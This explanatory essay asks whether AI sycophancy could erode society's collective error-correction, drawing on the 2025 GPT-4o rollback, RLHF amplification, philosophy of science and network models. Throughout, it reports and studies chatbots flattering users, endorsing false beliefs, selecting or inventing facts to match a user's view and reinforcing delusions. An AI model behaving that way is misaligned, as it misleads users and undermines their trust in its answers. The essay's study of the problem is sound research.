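# Could Widespread AI Validation Weaken Society's Ability to Correct Its Errors?

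## How a society finds its errors, and what AI validation is

Collective error-correction is the process by which a society notices false beliefs and bad decisions, raises objections, weighs them and revises what it believes or does. Peer review, journalism and public deliberation contribute to it. AI validation means an AI system affirming a user's beliefs, decisions or self-image, whether or not this is warranted. Chatbots such as ChatGPT tend to agree with their users, and some researchers fear that over decades this will weaken collective error-correction. Others expect AI to strengthen it by giving people better information and making claims easier to check.

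### One error, four steps

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind its chatbot, ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to the company's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of them named sycophancy as the problem, and the company had no pre-launch test for it. The model scored well on the standard evaluations, and a small number of users in a trial seemed to like it, so OpenAI went ahead. The update had reached everyone by Friday 25 April. After two days of watching usage and user feedback, the company concluded that it had made a mistake. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions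 the model receives before each conversation), and on Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

Correcting an error like this takes four steps. Someone notices that something is wrong. Someone objects to people who can act on it. Others weigh the objection against the case for the other side. Then the belief or decision changes. At OpenAI, the testers noticed the problem in time and objected, though not very precisely, but the weighing went wrong. Managers weighed a few people's impressions against favourable numbers, some of which measured how much users liked the model. A flattering model does well on such a measure, so the trial was unlikely to expose the fault.

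Peer review mainly serves the second and third steps, because referees raise objections to a manuscript and an editor judges how serious they are. Journalism does most for noticing errors and objecting to them in public, since reporters look for problems that organisations would rather ignore. Deliberation in a parliament, a jury room or a public debate is a way of weighing objections. None of these guarantees the last step, because the author still has to correct the paper and the minister still has to change the policy. A society can therefore produce many well-argued objections and still correct very few errors.

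### Kinds of sycophancy

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter users beyond what the evidence supports. It is narrower than AI validation, which also includes warranted agreement, such as a chatbot confirming that a user's sum is correct.

In *Alignment Without Understanding*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) sort sycophancy by what the AI goes along with. Informational sycophancy confirms a false claim, such as a user's assertion that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Cognitive sycophancy endorses an opinion or an inference, as when a student who has failed one exam concludes that their future is ruined and the chatbot agrees. Affective sycophancy reinforces a feeling, as when the chatbot tells a user who is furious with a colleague that anyone would be just as angry.

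Affirmation of the person is harder to identify, because there is often no fact to check the answer against. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image that a person tries to keep up in front of others. It defines social sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's face. This includes some behaviour that does not look like agreement, such as softening a criticism until little of it remains, or accepting a premise that should be challenged. In one example, a longboarder who had had some bad falls and a near miss with a car asked how to become more fearless. A human adviser replied that the fear was healthy. GPT-4o offered strategies for a more positive mindset, an answer that contained no factual error.

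Researchers have mostly tested for the kinds of sycophancy that are easy to score. According to *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), existing tests concentrate on explicit agreement and on whether a model abandons correct answers under pressure, while forms directed at the person have received less attention. One such form is moral sycophancy, where the AI takes the user's side in a conflict, whichever side that is. Two people who have quarrelled could consult the same chatbot and each be told they are right.

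Du and colleagues point out that people often flatter each other in front of bystanders, such as at a meeting or in a classroom, and that bystanders can ridicule the flattery. A chatbot usually flatters its user in private, where nobody else can notice or object. That privacy may matter more for error-correction than the flattery itself.

### How training on approval produces it

Developers shape a chatbot's manner partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, a program that scores any answer. The larger the gap between two answers' scores, the more likely the model predicts people are to prefer the higher-scoring one. The developers then train the chatbot to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying too far from the model they started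 with.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this procedure makes a model more sycophantic. In the idealised case, training multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β measures how hard the developer pushes for reward, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Agreement with a user's false belief becomes more common exactly when the average e^(βr) is larger for agreeing answers than for correcting ones.

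Suppose, as an invented example, that the starting model endorses a false claim in 30% of its answers and corrects it in the rest, and that every endorsement earns half a point more reward than every correction. With β at 2, the ratio of endorsements to corrections grows by a factor of about 2.7, and the share of endorsements rises to about 54%. If corrections earn the extra half point instead, the share falls to about 14%. If the starting model endorses the claim only 1% of the time, the share stays below 3% even when the reward favours endorsement, so a model that rarely makes the error at the start has some protection. Under strong optimisation, a few endorsing answers with extreme scores can raise the share of endorsements even where corrections score better on average.

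The procedure therefore amplifies a preference that was already in the reward, and Shapira and colleagues trace that preference to the people who compare the answers. If these people favour answers that match the user's stance, the reward model will too. Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps in favour of such answers were common in their computational experiments. Cheng and colleagues found that the preference data developers use for training also rewards social sycophancy. Sycophancy is not inevitable, however. Shapira and colleagues also derive a penalty on agreement that stops the increase in sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible.

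The GPT-4o update fits this account fairly well. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let testers' concerns block a launch even when user trials look good.

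### How many people use chatbots, and for what

When the faulty update went out, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By December 2026, the figure was about 1.2 billion, according to Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026). That figure probably includes some double counting, because one person with several accounts or devices can appear more than once, as Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) notes.

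The best recent survey of what people do with chatbots covers only the United States. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February. About half use chatbots, and roughly a quarter use them daily. Around four in ten use them to search for information, 13% to get news and one in ten for emotional support. Good Morning America reported that 20% use them for medical advice, according to the same survey.

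Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a sample of about 639,000 conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, from March and April, filtered for unique users. In roughly 6% of them, the user wanted to know what to do in their own life. Health accounted for 27% of these requests and careers for 26%, followed by relationships (12%) and personal finance (11%). The share of users who ever ask for such guidance is probably higher than 6%, since the sample leaves out each person's other conversations.

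### The worry, link by link

A popular version of the worry concerns the individual user. Huffington (2026), in *The Problem With AI Flattering Us*, argues that people like answers that agree with them, that their liking feeds back into training, and that AI is on course to become "a giant mirror to our illusions". The worry about society needs several more steps:

1. AI systems affirm their users.
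2. Users become surer of their views and less willing to revise them.
3. They seek out less disagreement and tolerate less of it.
4. Institutions that live on disagreement lose contributors, readers or rigour.
5. Errors last longer.
6. The loss builds up over decades.

Each link needs its own evidence. Conversation records can establish link 1. Link 2 calls for experiments with a no-chat control, a comparison group that makes the same judgment without talking to an AI system. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) describes some experiments in which chatbots instructed to flatter left people more certain. Testing link 3 would require following the same people for months or years. Du and colleagues argue that constant affirmation leaves users out of practice at facing disagreement, but they did not test this theory. Links 4 and 5 should leave traces in institutional records,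 such as the number of people willing to review papers or the time between an error's publication and its correction. Nobody can observe link 6 yet because ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, so the nearest substitute is the history of earlier technologies.

A long chain can be unlikely even when each link is likely. Someone who gives each of the six links a 70% chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about a 12% chance. Even if a link holds, its effect may be too small to matter. But harm can also occur without every link. For example, a minister whose chatbot endorses a bad plan may dismiss a sound objection even if nobody's newspaper reading has changed.

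### What else could go wrong, and for what other reasons

Error-correction could fail in two nearly opposite ways. Under fragmentation, people or groups drift apart because each is confirmed in its own view. People may still raise plenty of objections, but the other side has stopped listening to them, so the objections aren't properly weighed. Under homogenization, people or texts become more alike because people draw on the same or similar AI systems. Noticing fails first in this case, because if everyone has absorbed the same mistake from the same source, nobody is in a position to see it.

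Sycophancy points most directly towards fragmentation, since a sycophantic chatbot tells each user something different. But fragmentation can occur alongside homogenisation. A chatbot might endorse opposite conclusions for two users while giving both the same few facts and phrases. When people who disagreed move closer together after using AI, that is evidence against fragmentation, but it reduces error only if they have moved towards the truth.

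AI could also weaken the same institutions without validating anyone. Suppose a scientific journal begins to publish more flawed papers. Chatbots may have assured researchers that weak work was ready to submit, which would be validation. Or the referees may have stopped reading closely and let an AI system write their reports. In that case AI has replaced human effort, and the harm could occur even if the system were blunt. Or AI-written manuscripts may be arriving faster than the editors can handle them. This is flooding, which can happen without any flattery because AI makes text easy to produce.

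From outside, all of these look like a decline in the journal's standards. One way to tell them apart is to imagine that every chatbot stopped flattering people tomorrow. Authors would get franker advice, but referees would still be inattentive and the pile of manuscripts would remain. The remedy for validation is to change how chatbots are trained, while replacement calls for rules about who does the reviewing, and flooding calls for limits or filters on submissions. A falling indicator of institutional health is therefore weak evidence about validation until someone has ruled out the other causes.

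### The opposing case

Skeptics can accept that chatbots flatter users and still dispute nearly everything after that. Their main argument is that flattery comes with information. A chatbot that leans towards the user's side still mentions facts and counterarguments that the user might never have thought of alone. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this with 1,500 participants in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* and found that sycophantic advice brought people with opposite leanings closer together. They also asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82.3% expected the participants to move apart. Expert alarm alone is therefore poor evidence for link 2.

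Conlon and Schwardmann also explain why flattery might do little damage. People discount a shop assistant's praise because they know its purpose, and they can learn to do the same with a chatbot. If they correctly anticipate how biased its answers are in their favour, they can correct for the bias, however large, and keep the information. Flattery then misleads only people who are naive about it or who get more of it than they are used to. The worry therefore still applies to inexperienced users and after sudden changes like the GPT-4o update. But a population that grows up with chatbots may also become harder to fool, contrary to the assumption in the chain above that the damage accumulates.

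The worry about AI validation is most persuasive if we assume that chatbots displace candid critics, but many people have no such critic, and friends flatter too. Anthropic found users who had turned to Claude because they could not reach or afford a professional. In the Pew survey, three in ten adults felt that chatbots help to keep them informed, while 5% felt the opposite, though people whom a chatbot had flattered into overconfidence might well also say that it keeps them informed.

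AI could also help institutions at each of the four steps. It can check every reference in a manuscript, which no referee has time to do. It can help a junior employee turn a vague unease into a precise objection, which OpenAI's testers lacked. It can set out the strongest arguments on both sides for the people who must weigh them, and once an error is known, it can trace which later work relied on it. Developers can also repair the AI itself. OpenAI replaced a faulty model for all its users in about a day, but no one can correct a prejudice held by half a billion people that quickly.

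On the hopeful view, better-informed people bring better objections to institutions that can examine more of them, so society corrects its errors sooner. This argument needs evidence for every step, just as the fearful one does, because a person who decides better after talking to a chatbot has not yet helped anyone else find a mistake.

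## Why a group can get worse at finding errors while its members get better

People often find each other's errors more easily than their own, and several philosophers and social scientists have based their accounts of knowledge on this. If members of a group correct one another, the group's reliability depends on how good each member is at finding errors, how the members differ, and who hears from whom. A tool such as a chatbot could therefore improve every member and still make the group worse at finding errors.

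### Why the critic should be somebody else

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gave several reasons for letting people contest even an opinion nearly everyone holds. The opinion may be false, or it may be only partly true, with dissenters holding the rest of the truth. Even if it is wholly true, people who never have to defend it forget the reasons for it and eventually what it means. By this last argument, a chatbot that gave only correct answers could still leave its users worse at judging whether an answer is correct.

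Mill also thought people needed to hear opposing arguments from "persons who actually believe them", not only from their own teachers. A chatbot can state an opponent's case, and may do it better than most opponents would, but the user has to ask for it and can close the window when it becomes uncomfortable.

Karl Popper, in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), imagined a Robinson Crusoe who builds laboratories on his island and writes papers that happen to match the findings of real scientists. Popper denied that this was science, because nobody else can check Crusoe's results or correct the prejudices he doesn't know he has, and he never has to explain his work to someone who hasn't done it. Popper thought scientific objectivity comes from many people criticising each other in public and does not require any of them to be impartial.

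The sociologist Robert Merton reached a similar view about science. *The Normative Structure of Science* (Merton, 1942) lists organized skepticism among the norms of science and calls it both a methodological and an institutional mandate. Merton saw no good evidence that scientists are unusually honest, and he attributed the rarity of fraud to the scrutiny they face from fellow experts, whatever their character.

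Self-criticism also has a limit that effort cannot remove. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), the philosopher Helen Longino argued that data support a hypothesis only together with background assumptions, and that people who all share an assumption are unlikely to notice it. A community therefore needs critics with different assumptions. It also needs recognised places for criticism, shared standards, a habit of responding to objections, and enough equality that people judge an objection on its merits.

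The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber added a psychological explanation in *The Enigma of Reason* (2017). They argue that human reasoning evolved for use between people, to persuade others and to avoid being persuaded too easily. This would explain why people accept weak, one-sided reasons when defending their own view but demand better ones when someone else defends a view. *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) tested this asymmetry. Participants solved logic problems and gave reasons for their answers. Later, the researchers showed them one of their own arguments as if another participant had written it. More than half of those who didn't recognize the argument as their own rejected it, and they did so more often when their original answer was wrong.

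If Mercier and Sperber are right, confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes) does less harm in a group than in a person alone, because each side builds its own case and attacks the other's. But this works only if the two sides meet. Someone who tries a weak argument on an agreeable chatbot and is told it is strong may never take it to the person who would have found the flaw.

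### What a shared source does to a majority

The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that a group can be much more accurate than its members when they err separately. Suppose 101 people vote on a question with one right answer, and each has a 60% chance of getting it right, independently of the others. The majority is then right about 98% of the time, because 51 people rarely make the same mistake by coincidence.

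Now suppose the voters all have an adviser who is right 95% of the time. Any voter who wants to be right should follow the adviser, since 95% is far better than 60%. But if they all do, the majority is right only when the adviser is. Each voter's accuracy rises from 60% to 95%, but the majority's falls from 98% to 95%, so the group makes more than twice as many mistakes.

This result can occur even when only some voters copy the adviser. The figures below assume that the rest keep voting independently.

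| Voters who follow the adviser | Average voter is right | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 98% |
| 10 | 63% | 99% |
| 20 | 67% | 97% |
| 30 | 70% | 95% |
| 101 | 95% | 95% |

Ten followers help the group because they add some good votes, and the other 91 voters can usually outvote them when the adviser is wrong. With 30 followers, the adviser almost completely determines the decision. When the adviser is wrong, the group gets the right answer only if at least 51 of the remaining 71 voters are right, which happens about 3% of the time.

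What happens after a mistake may matter more than the loss of accuracy. When a majority of 101 independent voters chooses the wrong answer, on average about 49 of them have still voted for the right one, so many people can reopen the question. When all of them have followed a mistaken adviser, none of them has the right answer, and the group can't correct itself until an outsider or later events expose the mistake.

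This result depends on the numbers, though. An adviser who was right 99% of the time would improve the majority too. The 95% adviser would also improve it in a small group, since 11 independent voters at 60% produce a correct majority only about 75% of the time. Most editorial boards and expert panels are closer to 11 people than to 101, so a good shared adviser could help them a lot. The example also assumes that the adviser tells everyone the same thing. An adviser who told each voter that their first thought was correct would change no votes, so the majority would still be right 98% of the time. That kind of flattery would do its harm later, when voters who had become too sure of themselves refused to reconsider.

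Real judges usually fall somewhere between full independence and copying. They make correlated errors, meaning mistakes that several of them tend to make together, so that none catches the others'. For numerical estimates there is a simple way to measure the cost. If n judges are equally accurate and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, their average is as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

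independent judges. With 100 judges and a correlation of just 0.1, this comes to about 9. Recruiting more people hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 10 in this case. At a correlation of 0.5, the hundred judges are worth about two.

A group's average estimate can become less accurate even as each member becomes more accurate, if their errors become more alike. If 100 people independently estimate a quantity, with no tendency to guess too high or too low and a typical error of 10 units each, their average will typically be off by 1 unit. If a common AI tool then halves everyone's typical error to 5 units but gives the errors a correlation of 0.1, the average will typically be off by about 1.7 units. Audits can measure how similar the errors of actual AI systems are.

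Institutions often work as a series of checks rather than a vote. A co-author, a referee and an editor may each check the same manuscript, and an error has to get past all three. If each catches half of the errors independently of the others, 12.5% get through (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If each becomes a little less careful and catches 40%, the share rises to 21.6%, so the journal publishes over 70% more errors even though no single check has become much worse.

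If three independent reviewers each catch 60% of errors instead of 50%, the share that gets past all three falls from 12.5% to 6.4%. Hopes for AI-assisted review rest on this kind of improvement. But suppose all three run the manuscript through the same system, which finds 70% of errors, and trust the result. The second and third checks then add nothing, and 30% of errors get through, more than twice the share missed when the reviewers worked independently and each caught only half.

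### Following the crowd for good reasons

Copying others can be sensible. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, uses a bag of red and blue marbles to show how sensible people can lose information that they have between them. Each person privately draws three marbles. They then take turns announcing which colour they think is more common in the bag, so later speakers hear the earlier announcements.

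Say you are fourth, you have drawn two blues and a red, and the first three people have all announced red. The first must have drawn at least two reds, so across your two draws blue is at best tied with red. The second person may have drawn the same as you and followed the first for the same reason, so their announcement adds only slightly more evidence for red. The third would have announced red whatever they drew, so you learn very little from them. You announce red, and everyone after you does the same. To an onlooker this looks like overwhelming agreement, but most of it depends on one or two people's marbles, and it can be wrong even when all the draws together favor blue.

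Economists call this an information cascade. Each person does better by listening to those before them, but the group does worse when everyone does this. Zollman likens it to a public goods problem, since people reasonably pursuing their own interests produce too little independent evidence. In laboratory experiments, groups wasted much of the information available to them, broadly in line with the theory. Some participants ignored the crowd and announced the guess that their own marbles supported, which helped the people after them.

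If someone can occasionally get evidence strong enough to outweigh any number of announcements, a group that goes on long enough will end up with the right answer. Participants could also avoid the problem by showing each other their marbles instead of announcing conclusions. This suggests that a chatbot that passes on evidence is safer for a group than one that passes on verdicts, even good ones.

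### When less communication helps

Sharing evidence does not solve every problem, because in science and in much of life people have to decide which evidence to collect. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) illustrates this with four medical researchers choosing between an old treatment and a new one that is in fact better. They put the probability that the new one is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, and each tests the treatment they think more promising. By bad luck, the two who test the new one both get mildly discouraging results.

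If all four researchers see both results, their probabilities fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. All are below one half, so nobody tests the new treatment again. More work on the old treatment cannot reveal the mistake, so it goes undiscovered even though nobody has reasoned badly. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own disappointing result, she would still have put the probability at about 0.56 and tested the new treatment again.

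Zollman then simulated groups of up to about ten researchers, with 10,000 runs for each arrangement. Groups whose members saw only their two neighbours' results found the better option more often than groups whose members saw everyone's, but they took much longer. Among all possible networks of up to six people, those with fewer connections were generally more reliable but slower. In a sparse network, a run of unlucky results reaches fewer people, so somebody elsewhere continues to test the option that the others have given up.

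*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) reports reruns of Zollman's model with other settings, in which isolation helped only when the problem was very hard. In Zollman's original simulations, the better option succeeded 50.1% of the time and the worse one 50%. With six researchers, raising the better option's rate to 51% cut the sparse network's advantage to about two percentage points, and at 53% the advantage had practically vanished. Larger groups also needed isolation less. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, fully connected groups reached the right answer in 99.1% of runs and sparse ones in all of them, but the fully connected groups took an average of 20 rounds and the sparse ones 1,977.

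Rosenstock and colleagues also point to variants in which the result reverses. Well-connected groups can do better when researchers sometimes test an option they think is inferior, or when some members are trying to push the community towards a particular view. Cutting communication is therefore poor general advice. Across the models, temporary disagreement is valuable when some people continue with an unpopular option long enough to give it a fair test. *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks* (Jonard, Reijula and Marengo, 2025) compared five ways of preventing premature agreement, including larger communities and stronger prior beliefs, and found that gains in accuracy often required substantial resources.

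### When stubbornness helps

A stubborn person can have the same effect as a missing connection. Gabriel and O'Connor (2026), in *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning*, added stubbornness to a model much like Zollman's. Their simulated agents choose between two slot machines, one paying out 50% of the time and the other 49.9%. In each round, every agent picks the machine they currently think is better, plays it 1,000 times, and shares the results with everyone.

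The agents always accept their own results but are biased against other agents' results that don't fit their beliefs. They calculate how probable a reported result would be if their present beliefs were right, then raise that probability to a power t to get their chance of accepting the result. When t is zero, they accept everything. When t is 0.5, they have a 32% chance of accepting a result they considered 10% likely.

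Gabriel and O'Connor simulated 1,000 groups for each setting. In this version, groups with more bias agreed on the better machine more often, up to the highest level of bias tested (0.75). Agents who favoured the better machine did not abandon it after a few bad reports, so the group kept collecting evidence on both machines. Bias again slowed agreement. All the unbiased groups agreed within 10,000 rounds, while a few of the most biased still had not after 30,000. A group that must act soon might sensibly prefer a quicker decision, even if it is more often wrong.

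The benefit disappears if the bias becomes absolute. In the larger study this model comes from, Gabriel and O'Connor also tested agents who rejected any result they found too improbable. Some who preferred the worse machine then never accepted the evidence that would have changed their minds, and groups split permanently into camps. In the first version, even a very stubborn agent occasionally accepts such evidence, which is enough for the group to eventually agree.

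If a chatbot encourages a researcher to persist with an unfashionable theory, the rest of the field may benefit even if the encouragement was undeserved. But Gabriel and O'Connor's stubborn agents keep testing their favourite option, report the results honestly, and take their own failures into account. Flattery may weaken these habits. A user who hears that an idea is already proven has less reason to test it, and without testing, their persistence gives the field no evidence. The benefit in the models also depends on having stubborn agents on more than one side, because the group learns little about an option that nobody defends.

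Even where bias helps, relying on it is risky. In a talk at LSE, Zollman presented another model in which biased scientists outperformed unbiased ones, but small changes in who was connected to whom could turn an excellent community into an abysmal one. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, compare ways of maintaining a variety of approaches and warn that these methods can also delay agreement on a successful theory. Science has less drastic ways to maintain variety, such as funding several approaches at once, but the general public has no funding body to do this.

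### Good members, good groups

In *The Independence Thesis*, Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks asked how far this gap between individuals and groups extends. Their thesis is that rational individuals can form an irrational group and that irrational individuals can form a rational one. To test it, they counted a method of inquiry as good if someone who uses it will, in the long run, almost always choose the best available option.

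For the first half, they describe a researcher who usually works on the theory with the best record but sometimes tries one at random, less often as time passes. Working alone, she tries a random theory with probability 1/n in round n. This probability shrinks slowly enough that she never permanently stops exploring, and she eventually finds the best theory. It seems reasonable for her to explore less when she can see other people's results, because she already has more evidence. If she sees twice as many experiments as she performs, the probability becomes 1/n², and she would make fewer than two random trials on average over an endless career. If her colleagues follow the same policy, they may all stop exploring before anyone has tested the best theory properly, even though each of them would have found it alone.

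In the reverse case, every researcher has a favourite theory. They return to it now and then, less and less often, and otherwise work on whichever theory has the best record so far. None of them is reliable alone, because someone whose favourite is a poor theory may never test a better one properly, but a connected group is reliable if every theory is somebody's favourite. Someone will then return to the best theory often enough to test it properly, and the others will gradually adopt it as they see the results.

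Some individual methods do guarantee that the group succeeds, however. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues also considered methods that lead the user to the best option whatever the people around them do, even if those people persist in error for ever. A group whose members all use such methods will succeed too, whereas methods that work for someone alone don't guarantee this. A person who checks important claims even when all their colleagues and their chatbot agree is closer to this stronger standard than one who simply has accurate beliefs.

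These theorems describe what happens eventually, so they don't limit how long a group may stay wrong. They also show what is possible but not how common it is. In *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, Rich and Liu (2024) urge scepticism about explaining a real group's success by its members' irrationality. Using information cascades as their main example, they suggest that such cases may be better understood as cooperation. A participant who announces what their own marbles suggest, against the crowd's verdict, looks irrational only if we assume they cared solely about their own score.

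So how stubborn or well-informed individuals are does not by itself show how well their group finds errors. If an experiment finds that people give more accurate answers after consulting a chatbot, they could be like the 101 voters with their adviser, each better than before but all wrong on the same occasions. If another finds that people cling harder to their opinions, they could be like the advocates who get every theory a hearing. To tell these cases apart, researchers need facts about the group that tests of individuals usually leave out, such as whether people's remaining mistakes coincide and whether anyone is still testing the option that most have rejected.

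## Mathematical models of people who consult an agreeable AI

The researchers in Zollman's simulations learn only from experiments and from one another. Since 2025, several teams have added an AI system to models of this kind. In one, a chatbot flatters a single user. In another, an AI repeats a crowd's opinion back to the crowd. In a third, an AI gives everyone accurate personal advice, and in a fourth, it averages the views of a divided society. Such models can show what would have to be true for a harm to occur, but not how real people behave. The results of each model depend mostly on one or two assumptions.

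### One user and a flattering chatbot

Some people have come out of long chatbot conversations convinced that they had made a great mathematical discovery or were trapped in a false universe. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) asked whether such delusions require faulty reasoning. The user in their model is an ideal Bayesian, who revises her beliefs exactly according to the rules of probability.

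Say she wants to know whether vaccines are safe. They are, but she starts out 50% sure. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, chosen in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, there is a 70% chance that she says so.
2. The bot looks up two facts. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing away from it.
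3. The bot reports one fact. With probability π it is sycophantic and reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates her belief.

A naive user assumes that the bot always picks what to report at random. An alarming report has probability 3/5 if vaccines are dangerous and 2/5 if they are safe, so it multiplies her odds on danger by 1.5. A reassuring report divides them by 1.5. Once she has heard twelve more alarming reports than reassuring ones, her odds on danger are 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1, and she is more than 99% sure of the false claim that vaccines are dangerous. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic spiral.

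They simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of 11 values of π. An impartial bot (π = 0) misled the user in fewer than 1% of conversations, through runs of unlucky facts. The rate was already significantly higher at π = 0.1, and it reached 50% when the bot always flattered. They also simulated a bot that invented random claims instead of flattering, and it misled users less often at every value of π above zero. Random falsehoods tend to cancel out, but flattery compounds because a user who slightly suspects danger early on is more likely to say so, and the bot then confirms it.

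Forbidding the bot to lie helps but doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the bot always flatters but may report only true facts. When the user voices the false view, at least one of the two facts supports it 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), so she hears misleading evidence 64% of the time, compared with 40% if the bot picked a fact at random. When she voices the true view, she hears misleading evidence only if both facts are misleading, which happens 16% of the time. Once she is more than about 71% sure of the falsehood, the next report is more likely to strengthen her error than to weaken it. These settings imply that such a bot leads a naive user into a catastrophic spiral in roughly one conversation in seven.

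Chandra and colleagues also modeled an informed user, who knows that the bot may flatter her but not how often. She estimates that rate, π, from the bot's answers while she learns about vaccines. Spirals were much rarer for this user. She recognized and ignored a bot that flattered constantly, but then learned little about vaccines. When π was between 0.1 and 0.5, spirals were still more common than with an impartial bot, because she partly trusted a bot that was often honest. The truthful flatterer misled informed users more than the one that invented facts, probably because selecting facts is harder to detect than inventing them.

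The phrase "even in ideal Bayesians" therefore covers two different results. The naive user reasons perfectly from a false belief about her source and can end up badly mistaken. The informed user is right about how the bot works, which limits how often she is misled. By a general property of Bayesian updating, she can go from 50% to 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over all the degrees of flattery she considers possible. Even small rates can matter. Chandra and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who pointed out that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

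The large effect depends on the user mistaking selected or invented evidence for a random sample, and on her hearing from nobody else for 100 rounds. Honest reports of the same quality would help her only slowly. Each moves her an average of a fifth of a step towards the truth, while an invented report moves her a full step away, so it takes about five honest reports to undo one invented one. The model leaves out people with much stronger evidence, such as a doctor, who could undo an invented report in one conversation.

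In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) derived a related result that matters more for whole populations. In their model, the bot generates evidence as if the user's stated opinion were true. Suppose a user is 60% sure of view A, with the same likelihoods as before. The next report has a 52% chance of favouring A, which raises her confidence to 69%, and a 48% chance of favouring the rival view, B, which lowers it to 50%. Her expected confidence is still exactly 60%. Batista and Griffiths proved that this holds generally, so across many users the average belief doesn't move, whatever the truth is, while individuals grow more certain. If the conversations go on long enough, about 60% of these users end up sure of A and 40% sure of B, a split that a poll tracking only the average would miss.

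Real conversations provide some evidence of such a feedback loop. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) analysed 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people, many of them members of a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. An AI classifier marked each message that endorsed a delusion, and the team tested how well earlier messages predicted later ones. A model in which chatbot and user influenced each other fitted the data much better than one in which the chatbot only echoed the user. Users had a strong but brief influence on the chatbot, while its influence on them was weaker at first but lasted longer. The chatbot's earlier messages influenced its own later ones more than any other accumulated influence in the model, an effect that Chandra and colleagues' model leaves out. The study measured only how messages followed one another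 over time, in people selected because something had gone wrong, so its results support the mechanism but don't show that it caused the delusions or how common it is.

### A crowd that hears its own opinion

A chatbot can also validate people collectively. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) modelled an AI that learns its users' beliefs and repeats them back. They studied lock-in, a state in which a belief has become dominant and contrary evidence no longer dislodges it.

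In the model, a group of people are trying to estimate an unknown number, and each person repeatedly takes noisy measurements of it. In each round, the AI combines their current estimates into one and broadcasts it. Each person then combines the broadcast with their own measurements. They treat the AI as an independent source, although its estimate already contains their own earlier opinion, so they count the same evidence twice. This makes them overconfident, and the AI learns their overconfidence and broadcasts that too.

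The outcome depends on three quantities. N is the number of participants, including the AI, so there are N − 1 people. λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's reported confidence, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI's. Suppose one person's confidence rises by one unit. The AI's confidence then rises by λ₁, and this raises the confidence of each of the N − 1 people by λ₁λ₂. After one trip round the loop, the original unit has become

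(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

units, spread across the population, and these go round again.

If this factor is 0.9, the echoes fade. Each piece of evidence ends up counting about ten times (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on), but this applies to old and new evidence alike, so the group still approaches the truth. If the factor is 1.1, the echoes grow. After 50 trips, an early measurement counts about 117 times as much as a new one, and the group stays close to whatever the early measurements happened to suggest. The threshold is therefore (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1, which a group of 100 people crosses if λ₁ and λ₂ both exceed about 0.1.

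Qiu and colleagues proved that above the threshold the group is certain to settle on a false value, and it did so in all 15 of their simulated runs at 1.1. Any value that isn't exactly right counts as false, so if a hundred people took honest measurements at the start, the group's final answer might still be very close. But the group can no longer improve that answer, which matters most when the early evidence was poor or biased.

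The people in this model never talk to each other. According to the model's arithmetic, conversation would make things worse, because each extra link gives their opinions another path back to them. The general theorem applies to people as well as machines, so three friends who fully trusted each other's opinions, and never noticed their own coming back to them, would lock in without any AI. People traded opinions long before chatbots and still corrected some of their errors, so the model must leave out something that conversation does. A friend can say where she heard a claim, or object to it, whereas the agents in the model exchange only conclusions and levels of confidence.

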